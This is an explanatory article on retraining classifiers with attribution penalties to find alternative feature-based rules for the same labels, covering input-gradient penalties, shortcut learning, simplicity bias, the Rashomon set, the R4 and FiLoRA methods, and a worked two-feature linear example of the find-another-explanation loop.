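# Retraining models under attribution penalties to find alternative explanations for the same predictions

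## Why one dataset can support several accurate rules

Machine-learning models that sort photographs, documents or medical records often have more than one way to reach the right answer. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that in ImageNet-9, a collection of labelled photographs, the shape of a bird and a blue background both predict the label "bird". A model could learn either rule. If both predict the training labels equally well, nothing in the photographs favours one over the other, and the same collection could equally be used to train a detector of blue backgrounds.

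Retraining under an attribution penalty is a way to look for a rule that a model did not learn. A developer works out which parts of the input a trained model relies on, then trains another model with a penalty for relying on them. If the new model still predicts well, it is presumably using something else, though confirming that takes separate tests. Repeating the process gives a sequence of models. Researchers have tried this mostly on small image, text and tabular classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about the behavior of much larger systems.

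Retraining produces a second model, not a second explanation of the first. Suppose the original model labels birds by blue sky. If someone trains another network that uses shape, the original still relies on the sky and may still miss a robin on a brown lawn. The new network shows only that the same labels can be predicted another way. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls the repeated procedure "find-another-explanation", a name that makes it easy to think each new model explains the original.

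Different explanation methods often highlight different features of the same input, so one model can have several explanations. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish this disagreement from what they call decision-basis multiplicity, where several models give an input the same label based on different features. Attribution penalties are a tool for finding decision-basis multiplicity.

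### Losses, attributions and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an example and returns a probability for each possible label. Each example is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel, a weight for each word, or the values in a row of a table. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters in many small steps to lower a number called the training loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, added up over the training examples. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

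This sum depends only on the predicted probabilities. Two networks that both predict 0.9, one using the sky and the other using the wings, have the same loss, so training does not favor the one that uses the wings.

To find out which it was, one computes an attribution, a score for each feature saying how much it matters to the model's prediction on one example. The attribution most used in this line of work is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input features. For a classifier that gives the probability $p(x)$ of "bird" for an image $x$ with $D$ features, it is the list

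$$\nabla_x p(x) = \left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_D}\right).$$

If the entry for a pixel is 0.4, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.004. If the entry is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the probability. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed this vector as an explanation, with the entries of large absolute value indicating which features influence the decision.

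*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which scores the parts of an input without using derivatives. LIME makes many copies of the example with random parts removed, such as words from a document or patches from an image. It runs the model on each copy and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the outputs, and the coefficients of that model are the attribution. Because LIME needs only the model's outputs, it works on any classifier, including one whose internals are hidden. It measures the effect of removing whole chunks of the input, whereas a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change.

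LIME is much slower than computing gradients. On 784-pixel images of digits, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per LIME explanation and 0.000045 seconds per gradient. They used a laptop and different code for each method, so the comparison is only rough. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 images would take about a day with LIME and under three seconds with gradients. An attribution penalty needs new attributions at every training step, which makes LIME impractical. LIME also samples a fixed number of altered copies of the input, and in a long document, many words may never be removed in any of them.

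Gradients can shrink towards zero far from the boundary between two labels. A model that is almost certain of "bird" because the whole background is blue may barely react to a small change in any one pixel, though replacing the sky would change the prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that feature attribution often measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that a person would care about. From here on, "reliance" means how much the predictions change when a feature changes, regardless of the attribution.

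### Shortcuts and underspecification

Ordinary testing does not expose the model that looks at the sky, because the test images follow the same pattern as the training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller.

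An ordinary test set is a random sample of the same data as the training set, so it has the same regularities and cannot distinguish these three rules. A shifted test set can, because it breaks one of the relations that held in training, for instance by moving the stars. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used is a shortcut. Which features count as shortcuts therefore depends on the model's purpose. For someone who wanted a detector of blue backgrounds, the bird's shape would be the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. It performed worse on scans from new hospitals.

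D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline (the data, model type and training procedure) underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. A system of equations with more unknowns than equations is underspecified in the same sense.

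Some shortcuts have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on that dataset has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In the bird photographs, by contrast, a model that uses shape can be as accurate as one that uses the sky.

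Penalising the sky need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, but penalising the ink should reduce it somewhat. A developer who sees that drop may wrongly conclude that the penalty has failed.

### The Rashomon set

Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" to machine learning in 2001, for the situation in which several different models describe the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all networks of a given architecture, let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$, and let $L^*$ be the lowest error that any model in the class achieves. For a tolerance $\epsilon \geq 0$, the Rashomon set is

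$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L^* + \epsilon \,\}.$$

If the best model classifies 95% of examples correctly and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, every model with at least 94% accuracy belongs to the set. Choosing a large tolerance admits models that a careful user would reject. Apicella and colleagues use this version, which measures the tolerance from the best model's performance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures it from the performance of a reference model fixed in advance, which could be a flowchart already used in an emergency room.

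Nobody can list the whole set of accurate models for a neural network. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls enumeration generally intractable and sorts existing methods into three groups, which enumerate the set, sample from it, or search it for models with a chosen property. Training one network many times with different random seeds is sampling. Retraining under an attribution penalty is closer to search, because it looks for a model that relies on other features. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the penalised model stays in the set, so its accuracy needs checking each time.

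A model's high accuracy doesn't show what its predictions are based on. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph neural networks to predict a car's actions from the objects around it, and kept the 32 whose performance came within 5% of the best. They found that well-performing models differed substantially in which features mattered.

### Why new random seeds may not be enough

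Even if a dataset supports several rules, the easiest way to collect them, training the same network repeatedly from different random starting points, may not work. The obstacle is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to settle on the simplest predictive feature.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy available from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece when positive examples lie at one end of a scale and negative examples at the other, and four when the two alternate in five bands.

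They then built data with one simple, single-cut feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To measure reliance, they shuffled a feature across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the trained networks' ranking score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling all the complex features together left it at 1.0. This held even with 249 complex features.

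The same thing happened with images when Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. In a further synthetic test, the simple feature alone allowed 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and stayed at about 95%.

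Shah and colleagues also found that when they deleted the simple feature from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. So the networks were able to learn the other rule, but the simple feature had kept them from doing so. This is the rationale for retraining with an attribution penalty, which is meant to have the same effect as deleting the feature while leaving it in the data.

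In these experiments, retraining with new random seeds did not lead networks to learn a different rule. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature. Teney and colleagues report that varying seeds, architectures and training settings did not change the bias toward simple features. On their collages of images from four datasets, every model trained in the ordinary way used the handwritten digit. Earlier, Ross and colleagues had trained a network on tiny coloured images with two valid rules, and it learned the same rule at every random restart.

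All of these datasets are artificial, though, and most contain one feature that is clearly easier than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously and demonstrate it for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the networks people deploy.

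On less contrived data, the random seed sometimes matters a lot. D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines identical except for the seed can produce predictors that use different shortcuts, including in production-grade systems for medical imaging and language processing. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, up to about half of the test images received different labels from at least two models of nearly equal accuracy. On tabular data, the models' highest-scoring features generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied, even where the models agreed on the label.

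These results need not conflict. Models trained from different seeds probably all learn the same feature when one is much simpler than the others, and learn different features when several are about equally easy to learn, but none of these experiments tests that directly. A developer cannot tell beforehand which kind of dataset they have, and finding that several models all rely on the same feature is poor evidence that no other rule exists.

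### Where the idea came from

The method dates from a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who drew on two older ideas. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term to the training loss, built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, to make the outputs less sensitive to small input changes. That term applies to all features. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that justified each label. They made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted and trained the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original, which raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Ross and colleagues instead had the annotator mark the features that should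 not matter, and their penalty shrinks the input gradients of only those features. For datasets where nobody knows which features to mark, they proposed marking those with the largest input gradients in the previous model.

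## Penalising a model for relying on marked inputs

Ross and colleagues record what a model should ignore in a table with one row per training example and one column per feature. An entry of 1 marks a feature that should not matter for that example, and all other entries are 0. This table is the annotation mask, $A$, and it enters the training loss like this:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{c} y_{nc}\log \hat y_{nc}}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{c}\log \hat y_{nc}\Big)^{2}}_{\text{attribution penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

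Here $n$ runs over the examples, $d$ over the features and $c$ over the classes. The label $y_{nc}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nc}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class. The attribution penalty adds the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the derivative of the sum with respect to each marked feature, and squares it so that positive and negative slopes count alike. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to prediction error. Weight decay is a standard term that keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small, and Ross and colleagues set its weight $\mu$ to 0.0001.

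The penalty disappears if $A$ contains only zeros and applies to every feature's gradient if $A$ contains only ones, much as in Drucker and Le Cun's earlier method. The mask can differ between examples, which helps when the sky fills the top of one photograph and the left side of another. Most rows of $A$ can also be left as zeros. On a small synthetic dataset, masks on 50 images (0.2% of the data) were enough to make a network switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of them.

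Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features rather than reward large gradients on relevant ones. They chose this because an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero, whereas nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary.

Deleting the marked features would be simpler, but annotators make mistakes. If a mask covers a wingtip along with the sky, deletion prevents the model from using the wingtip at all. Under a penalty, the model can still use the wingtip if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. It can also use the sky under the same condition, so a penalty discourages a shortcut without ruling it out.

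### Why the penalty uses log-probabilities

The reason for using log-probabilities is easiest to see with two classes. Let $z$ be the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let $k$ be the slope of $z$ with respect to a marked feature. The aim is to shrink $k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = k\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log p}{dx} = k(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\log(1-p)}{dx} = -kp.$$

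Adding the last two gives the quantity inside the penalty, $k(1-2p)$.

| $p$ | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of $\log p$ alone | Gradient of the summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25k | 0.5k | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09k | 0.1k | −0.8k |
| 0.99 | 0.0099k | 0.01k | −0.98k |

The loss squares these numbers. For a photograph that the model calls "bird" with probability 0.99, a penalty on the gradient of the probability would be about $0.0001k^2$, while the penalty on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is about $0.96k^2$. If the model reached 0.99 by relying on the blue background, the first penalty would be almost zero, and it would shrink further as the probability approached 1. Raising the probability doesn't reduce the second penalty, so the model has to reduce $k$.

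The penalty has a weakness at the other end of the table, where $p = 0.5$ and the penalty is zero however large $k$ is. A model can therefore also lower the penalty by moving its probabilities towards 0.5, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this. With more than two classes, the summed gradient also vanishes whenever the model gives every class the same probability.

The choice seems to have mattered less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising the log-probability of the predicted class alone, as in the table's third column, and got comparable results, though the sum was slightly more stable. Possibly the single-class version has most of its effect early in training, before the model becomes confident.

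### Choosing the penalty strength

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, a held-out part of the training data. That doesn't work here, because the validation set contains the same shortcuts as the rest of the training data, which may lead them to choose a weak penalty.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest in that range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. For most of their datasets this meant a $\lambda$ of 1000, but that number does not carry over to other set-ups. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) used 10 and 0.01 for an input-gradient penalty on two similar datasets. Shao and colleagues' own loss averages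 the cross-entropy over examples but sums the penalty, which alone changes the scale of $\lambda$.

If $\lambda$ is much too large, the cross-entropy hardly affects training and the model does no better than random guessing. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a different failure on a two-dimensional toy problem with a penalty on all features. The network learned to set its gradients to zero in certain regions, usually near the edge of the training data. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network can use both rules, as it did over a wide range of settings on the coloured images in the 2017 paper.

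The penalty also makes training use more computation and memory. Suppose a model is $f = wx$, with one feature and one parameter. Its input gradient is $w$ and the penalty on that gradient is $w^2$, which training must then differentiate with respect to $w$. In a real network, this means differentiating through the calculation of the gradient. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretations are Useful* that every component of the network must then be twice differentiable, and that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed. When they applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to a large image network, they had to cut the batch size to 16 and could not search widely for good settings.

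### Penalising other attributions

Rieger and colleagues avoid this overhead by penalising an attribution called contextual decomposition, which does not use derivatives. For a group of features, such as all the pixels of a sticking plaster in a photograph of skin, it works forward through the network, splitting the signal at each layer into a part that comes from the group and a remainder. The group's part at the output is its score, and the penalty is the absolute difference between that score and a target chosen by the user, usually zero. Training then needs only the usual forward and backward pass, with a small constant amount of extra memory.

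Scoring groups also lets a penalty target features that a mask cannot isolate. In one test by Rieger and colleagues, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images inverted the colours. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so masking one would mask the other. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and left larger groups alone. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while a penalty on input gradients left it at 0.2%. Guessing would have given 10%, so even the better method only partly removed the reliance on colour. When the shortcut was a grey patch in a corner, which a mask can isolate, accuracy was 97.2% with contextual decomposition and 99.0% with input gradients, against 60.1% with no penalty.

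On real photographs of skin lesions the gain was small. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with patches out of training gave 0.88. The input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.75, though the small batches and limited search may account for some of the drop. The method also worked on text. Rieger and colleagues added a word to each film review in a training set, one for positive reviews and another for negative ones. On reviews without that pattern, the penalty raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%.

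Users can also choose a target that increases a feature's importance, which Ross and colleagues had avoided. Rieger and colleagues encouraged a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend to give race more weight. This was meant to let it learn how other features, such as age, are distributed differently by race. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 39%. Hiding race from the model lowered it only to 44%.

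Contextual decomposition needs a separate rule for splitting the signal in each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this may make the method difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which include today's large language models.

Any differentiable attribution could be penalised in the same way. One example is Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the later layers of an image network. Rieger and colleagues used it only as a check. After training with their penalty, the heatmaps were weaker over the coloured patches, particularly where a patch's colour was very different from the surrounding skin. Since training had not targeted Grad-CAM, this is somewhat better evidence that the model had come to rely less on the patches than a fall in the penalised score would be.

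Shao and colleagues started from influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses these functions to estimate how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. The calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and Ross had thought this might take too much computation for large networks. Shao and colleagues replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, in effect leaving it out. The remaining term measures how changing a feature of a training example would alter the update that the example makes to the model. They multiplied this term by the input gradient and penalised the square of the product on marked features.

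Training on digits with a decoy patch took nine minutes, compared with seven with input gradients, but needed fewer passes through the data to reach good test accuracy. Without the Hessian, however, the penalised quantity is no longer really an influence function. Shao and colleagues also allow mask entries of −1 for features that the model should use more, but their printed formula squares the mask, so it penalises those features exactly as it penalises the unwanted ones. They used only 0 and 1 in their coloured-image experiments.

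### Penalising a region around each example

All the penalties so far constrain the model only at the training examples. Suppose a patch is either dark or light in every training image. A network's output could be flat around both values and change steeply between them. The gradient with respect to the patch would then be zero at every training image, and so would the penalty, but swapping a dark patch for a light one would still change the prediction.

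Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose a method called R4 (robustly right for the right reasons) that penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around each example:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| A_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + A_n \odot \xi) \big\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the shift $\xi$ moves only the marked features, by a distance of less than $\epsilon$. If the masked gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the region, moving the marked features within it can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues state a slightly looser bound. A small penalty therefore limits how much the model actually relies on the marked features, at least over that distance. For the dark and light patches, $\epsilon$ would have to be large enough for the shift to reach the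 steep part of the step.

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for realistic networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Rand-R4 tries random shifts and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad shift. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each marked feature with a range of values and calculates the resulting range of gradients. It always overestimates the maximum, and it takes up to four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

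For images, these approximations do not match the objective, which penalises the size of the masked gradient. The printed formulas for all three versions measure how much the gradient changes between the example and the shifted copy, so they penalise curvature. A model whose output rises in a straight line with the patch's brightness has the same gradient everywhere and would incur no penalty, however steep the line. Ross had described a similar estimate from earlier work, which compares the gradients at an input and at a noisy copy because exact curvature penalties require too much computation with many features. The text version of Rand-R4 does use the size of the gradients.

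Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets. Three have planted shortcuts: digits and skin images with a telltale patch, and film reviews that begin with "spielberg" if positive and "jonah" if negative. The others are the skin-lesion photographs that Rieger and colleagues used, microscope images of plant leaves in which the background reveals the label, and a subset of ImageNet with human-identified shortcuts. For all but the ImageNet subset, the table gives worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions in the group of test examples the model handles worst, such as benign lesions with a patch. "Best earlier method" is the strongest rival other than the plain input-gradient penalty. Depending on the dataset, that rival either averaged gradients over noisy copies or added a limit on how much the output can change when marked features change.

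| Dataset | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | Best earlier method | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

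The best version of R4 beats the best earlier method by six to seven and a half percentage points on each image dataset in the table, and by about 14 on the film reviews. But the best version varies, and a developer without a shifted test set would not know which to pick. Some results also vary a lot between runs. For example, Rand-R4's score on plant leaves has a standard deviation of 29 points. Ghitu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model was to the relevant features compared with the marked ones on the ImageNet subset. This score rose from 48.5 without a penalty to 51.6 with the plain penalty and 68.5 with Adv-R4.

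On photographs of skin lesions, the plain penalty raised worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, and the network's gradients became tiny on both marked and unmarked features. Rieger and colleagues had also found this penalty harmful on the same photographs.

Annotation is usually the expensive part, but Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough for R4. On the digits, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy at every proportion of masks except zero. Inaccurate masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging the masks did the most damage, since they then covered features the model needed, while shrinking them did very little. An annotator who is unsure where the patch ends should therefore err towards a smaller mask.

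Ghitu and colleagues also found that weight decay may matter more than its place at the end of the loss suggests. On the digits, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay barely changed when they kept it at its tuned value and varied the number of masks, but fell quickly when they altered the weight decay instead. They suspect that in much of the earlier work weight decay either did most to prevent reliance on shortcuts or was essential to the result. Any comparison of attribution penalties therefore needs a control with the same weight decay and no penalty. Cert-R4 did not need weight decay on the digits, but its accuracy dropped rapidly when they changed the number of layers.

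### Large pretrained models

The largest networks in the R4 experiments were ResNet-18, an image model with about 11 million parameters, and BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) also tried to control which features a model relies on, using pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters that combine text with images or sound. They did not use an attribution penalty, so their results don't show whether one would work at that scale.

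FiLoRA freezes the pretrained model and uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train small additions to its weight matrices. It sorts these additions into groups meant for different kinds of evidence, such as a film's plot or the look of its poster. A written instruction, for example to ignore visual style, sets a gate between 0 and 1 that scales each group's additions. The loss can include a term that pushes the gates up or down to match the instruction, but it acts on the gates, not on input gradients.

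The training labels differ too. Ross and colleagues keep the same labels throughout and look for another way to predict them. A FiLoRA model trains on the film's true genre when the instruction favours the plot. When the instruction favours the poster, it trains on a substitute label, which another model produced by guessing the genre from the poster's appearance, so it learns to predict something slightly different.

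Chung and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded to small changes in each gate. With instructions to focus on the relevant evidence, the average response was 0.184 for the relevant groups and 0.071 for the shortcut groups. With instructions to ignore it, the averages were 0.069 and 0.153. Assigning the additions to groups at random nearly removed the difference between the two kinds of group. These averages measure sensitivity to the gates, not to the poster or the plot, and the frozen model can still use either. In a more direct test, Chung and colleagues removed the shortcut features from the input, and FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of models with ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning.

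## Repeating the penalty to obtain a sequence of models

Find-another-explanation, the loop that Ross and colleagues proposed for data that nobody has annotated, builds each mask from the models trained so far. It starts with an empty mask, so the first model trains in the ordinary way. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a new model under the current mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set.
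3. Mark every feature whose gradient is at least $c$ times as large as the largest one, ignoring signs.
4. Add the new marks to the mask and go back to step 1.

In symbols, with $f_t$ for the model of round $t$ and $L$ for the loss with the attribution penalty,

$$A_1 = 0, \qquad f_t = \arg\min_f L(f, A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c[\nabla_x f_t].$$

The function $M_c$ turns gradients into marks. The union sign means that an entry of the new mask is 1 if it is 1 in either the old mask or the new marks.

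### The cutoff and the union

Write $g_{nd}$ for the gradient with respect to feature $d$ on example $n$. The cutoff $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and $M_c$ marks the feature when

$$|g_{nd}| \geq c \, \max_j |g_{nj}|.$$

Ross and colleagues do not say whether "largest" means largest for that example or largest in the whole dataset. The formula above uses the largest for each example, so every example gets at least one mark, even if the model is so confident on it that all its gradients are tiny. With two classes, this choice also means that gradients of the probability and of its logarithm give the same marks, since switching between them multiplies all the gradients for an example by the same number.

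Ross and colleagues often used $c = 0.67$, which marks features whose gradients are at least two-thirds as large as the biggest. In their experiments, these made up about 2–5% of the gradient components, which would be roughly 16 to 39 pixels in a 784-pixel image. The number of marked components fell roughly exponentially as they raised $c$, so a modest change in the cutoff can greatly change the size of the mask.

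Each mask is the union of all earlier marks because, as Ross and colleagues put it in their conference talk, the third model should differ from both the first and the second. If each mask held only the latest marks, the third model could return to the first model's rule. The drawback is that the mask can only grow. If every round marked a new 5% of the features, it would cover all of them after 20 rounds.

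### A worked example with two features

A linear model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a quantity $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and two instruments measure it with added noise, giving $x_1$ and $x_2$. The noise has variance 0.1 in $x_1$ and 0.5 in $x_2$. Both noises have mean 0 and are independent of each other and of $y$.

The model predicts $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every example, so a single row $(a_1, a_2)$ can serve as the mask for the whole dataset. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the loss is

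$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] + \lambda\,(a_1w_1^2 + a_2w_2^2).$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to the two weights to zero gives

$$(1.1 + \lambda a_1)\,w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + (1.5 + \lambda a_2)\,w_2 = 1.$$

The variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.1 and 1.5. Marking a feature adds $\lambda$ to its variance in these equations, which has the same effect on the model as making the feature noisier. The table shows three rounds with $\lambda = 10$ and $c = 0.67$. The squared correlation measures how closely the output tracks $y$, regardless of the output's scale. The last measure is the share of examples on which the output and $y$ have the same sign, assuming that $y$ and the noises are normally distributed.

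| Round | Mask in training | Weights | Squared error | Squared correlation with $y$ | Correct sign | Mask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.77, 0.15) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 91% | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.03, 0.65) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 81% | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.083, 0.080) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 88% | (1, 1) |

In round one, the model relies mostly on $x_1$, the better instrument. The weight on $x_2$ is a fifth of the weight on $x_1$, well under the cutoff, so the loop marks only $x_1$.

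In round two, the penalty makes the model rely mostly on $x_2$. The error rises because $x_2$ is a worse measurement. A model that used $x_2$ alone could not get its error below 0.33, and this one reaches 0.31 because it still uses $x_1$ a little. The weight on $x_1$ is now 5% of the weight on $x_2$, so the loop marks $x_2$, which fills the mask.

Without the union, the mask for round three would be (0, 1). The weights would then be (0.90, 0.01), and the loop would alternate between the two instruments forever.

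### Why the third model goes back to the first feature

Although both features are marked, the third model still uses both. It gives $x_1$ more than twice the weight it had in round two, and slightly more weight than $x_2$. The penalty adds 10 to both variances, making them 11.1 for $x_1$ and 11.5 for $x_2$. In round two they were 11.1 and 1.5, which strongly favored $x_2$. Now that they are nearly equal, $x_1$ is useful again.

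A penalty on every feature amounts to ridge regression, a standard way to keep the weights of a linear model small. Ross compares a uniform gradient penalty to ridge regression applied to the model's local linear approximations. Ridge regression tends to share weight among correlated features. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the extreme case, where $k$ identical predictors each receive $1/k$ of the weight that one would receive alone. So a full mask leads to a blend of the rules that the loop has already found, with smaller weights, rather than to a third rule.

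The third model's error is high because its weights are smaller, which makes its outputs much too close to zero. But its outputs track $y$ more closely than the second model's, because averaging two measurements cancels some of their noise. Multiplying them by a suitable constant would cut the squared error from 0.71 to 0.13, whereas rescaling would barely reduce the second model's error. A developer who looked only at the error would think the third model had no information left about $y$, when it has more than the second.

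### When to stop

Ross and colleagues stop when accuracy falls, when the attributions stop changing, or when the attributions change only after a large increase in $\lambda$. These criteria give different stopping points in the two-feature example. The squared error rises in every round. The share of correct signs falls and then recovers, so someone using it would probably stop after round two or continue past round three. The weights change in every round, but the mask is full after round two, so a fourth model would be the same as the third.

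Stopping at the first fall in accuracy may also discard the model that the developer wanted. If the first instrument will be missing where the model is used, $x_1$ is a shortcut and the second model is the useful one, although its error is four times the first model's. It seems better to fix a tolerance in advance, as in the definition of the Rashomon set, and to check separately whether a new model's largest gradients fall on features that the mask already covers, as they all do in round three.

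Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, encountered conflicting signals on real data. They trained networks on METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset with measurements of gene activity, and ranked genes by each network's input-layer weights. This gives one list for the whole dataset, whereas Ross and colleagues have a mask for each example. They penalized each new network for ranking highly any of the earlier networks' top 25 genes. For comparison, they trained ten networks in the ordinary way.

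The ten ordinary networks had 65 different genes across their top-25 lists, and nine genes appeared in all ten. The three networks from the loop had 75 different genes, the most possible, so none of their lists overlapped. Chak and Anderson conclude that these lists are also disjoint from those of the ordinary networks, but in their own results 26 of the 75 genes also appear in the ordinary networks' lists. Their printed formulas reward overlap where they should penalise it. The code presumably penalises it, since the loop's three lists did not overlap with each other.

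| Measure | Ten ordinary networks | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.89–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.78–0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Test accuracy | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
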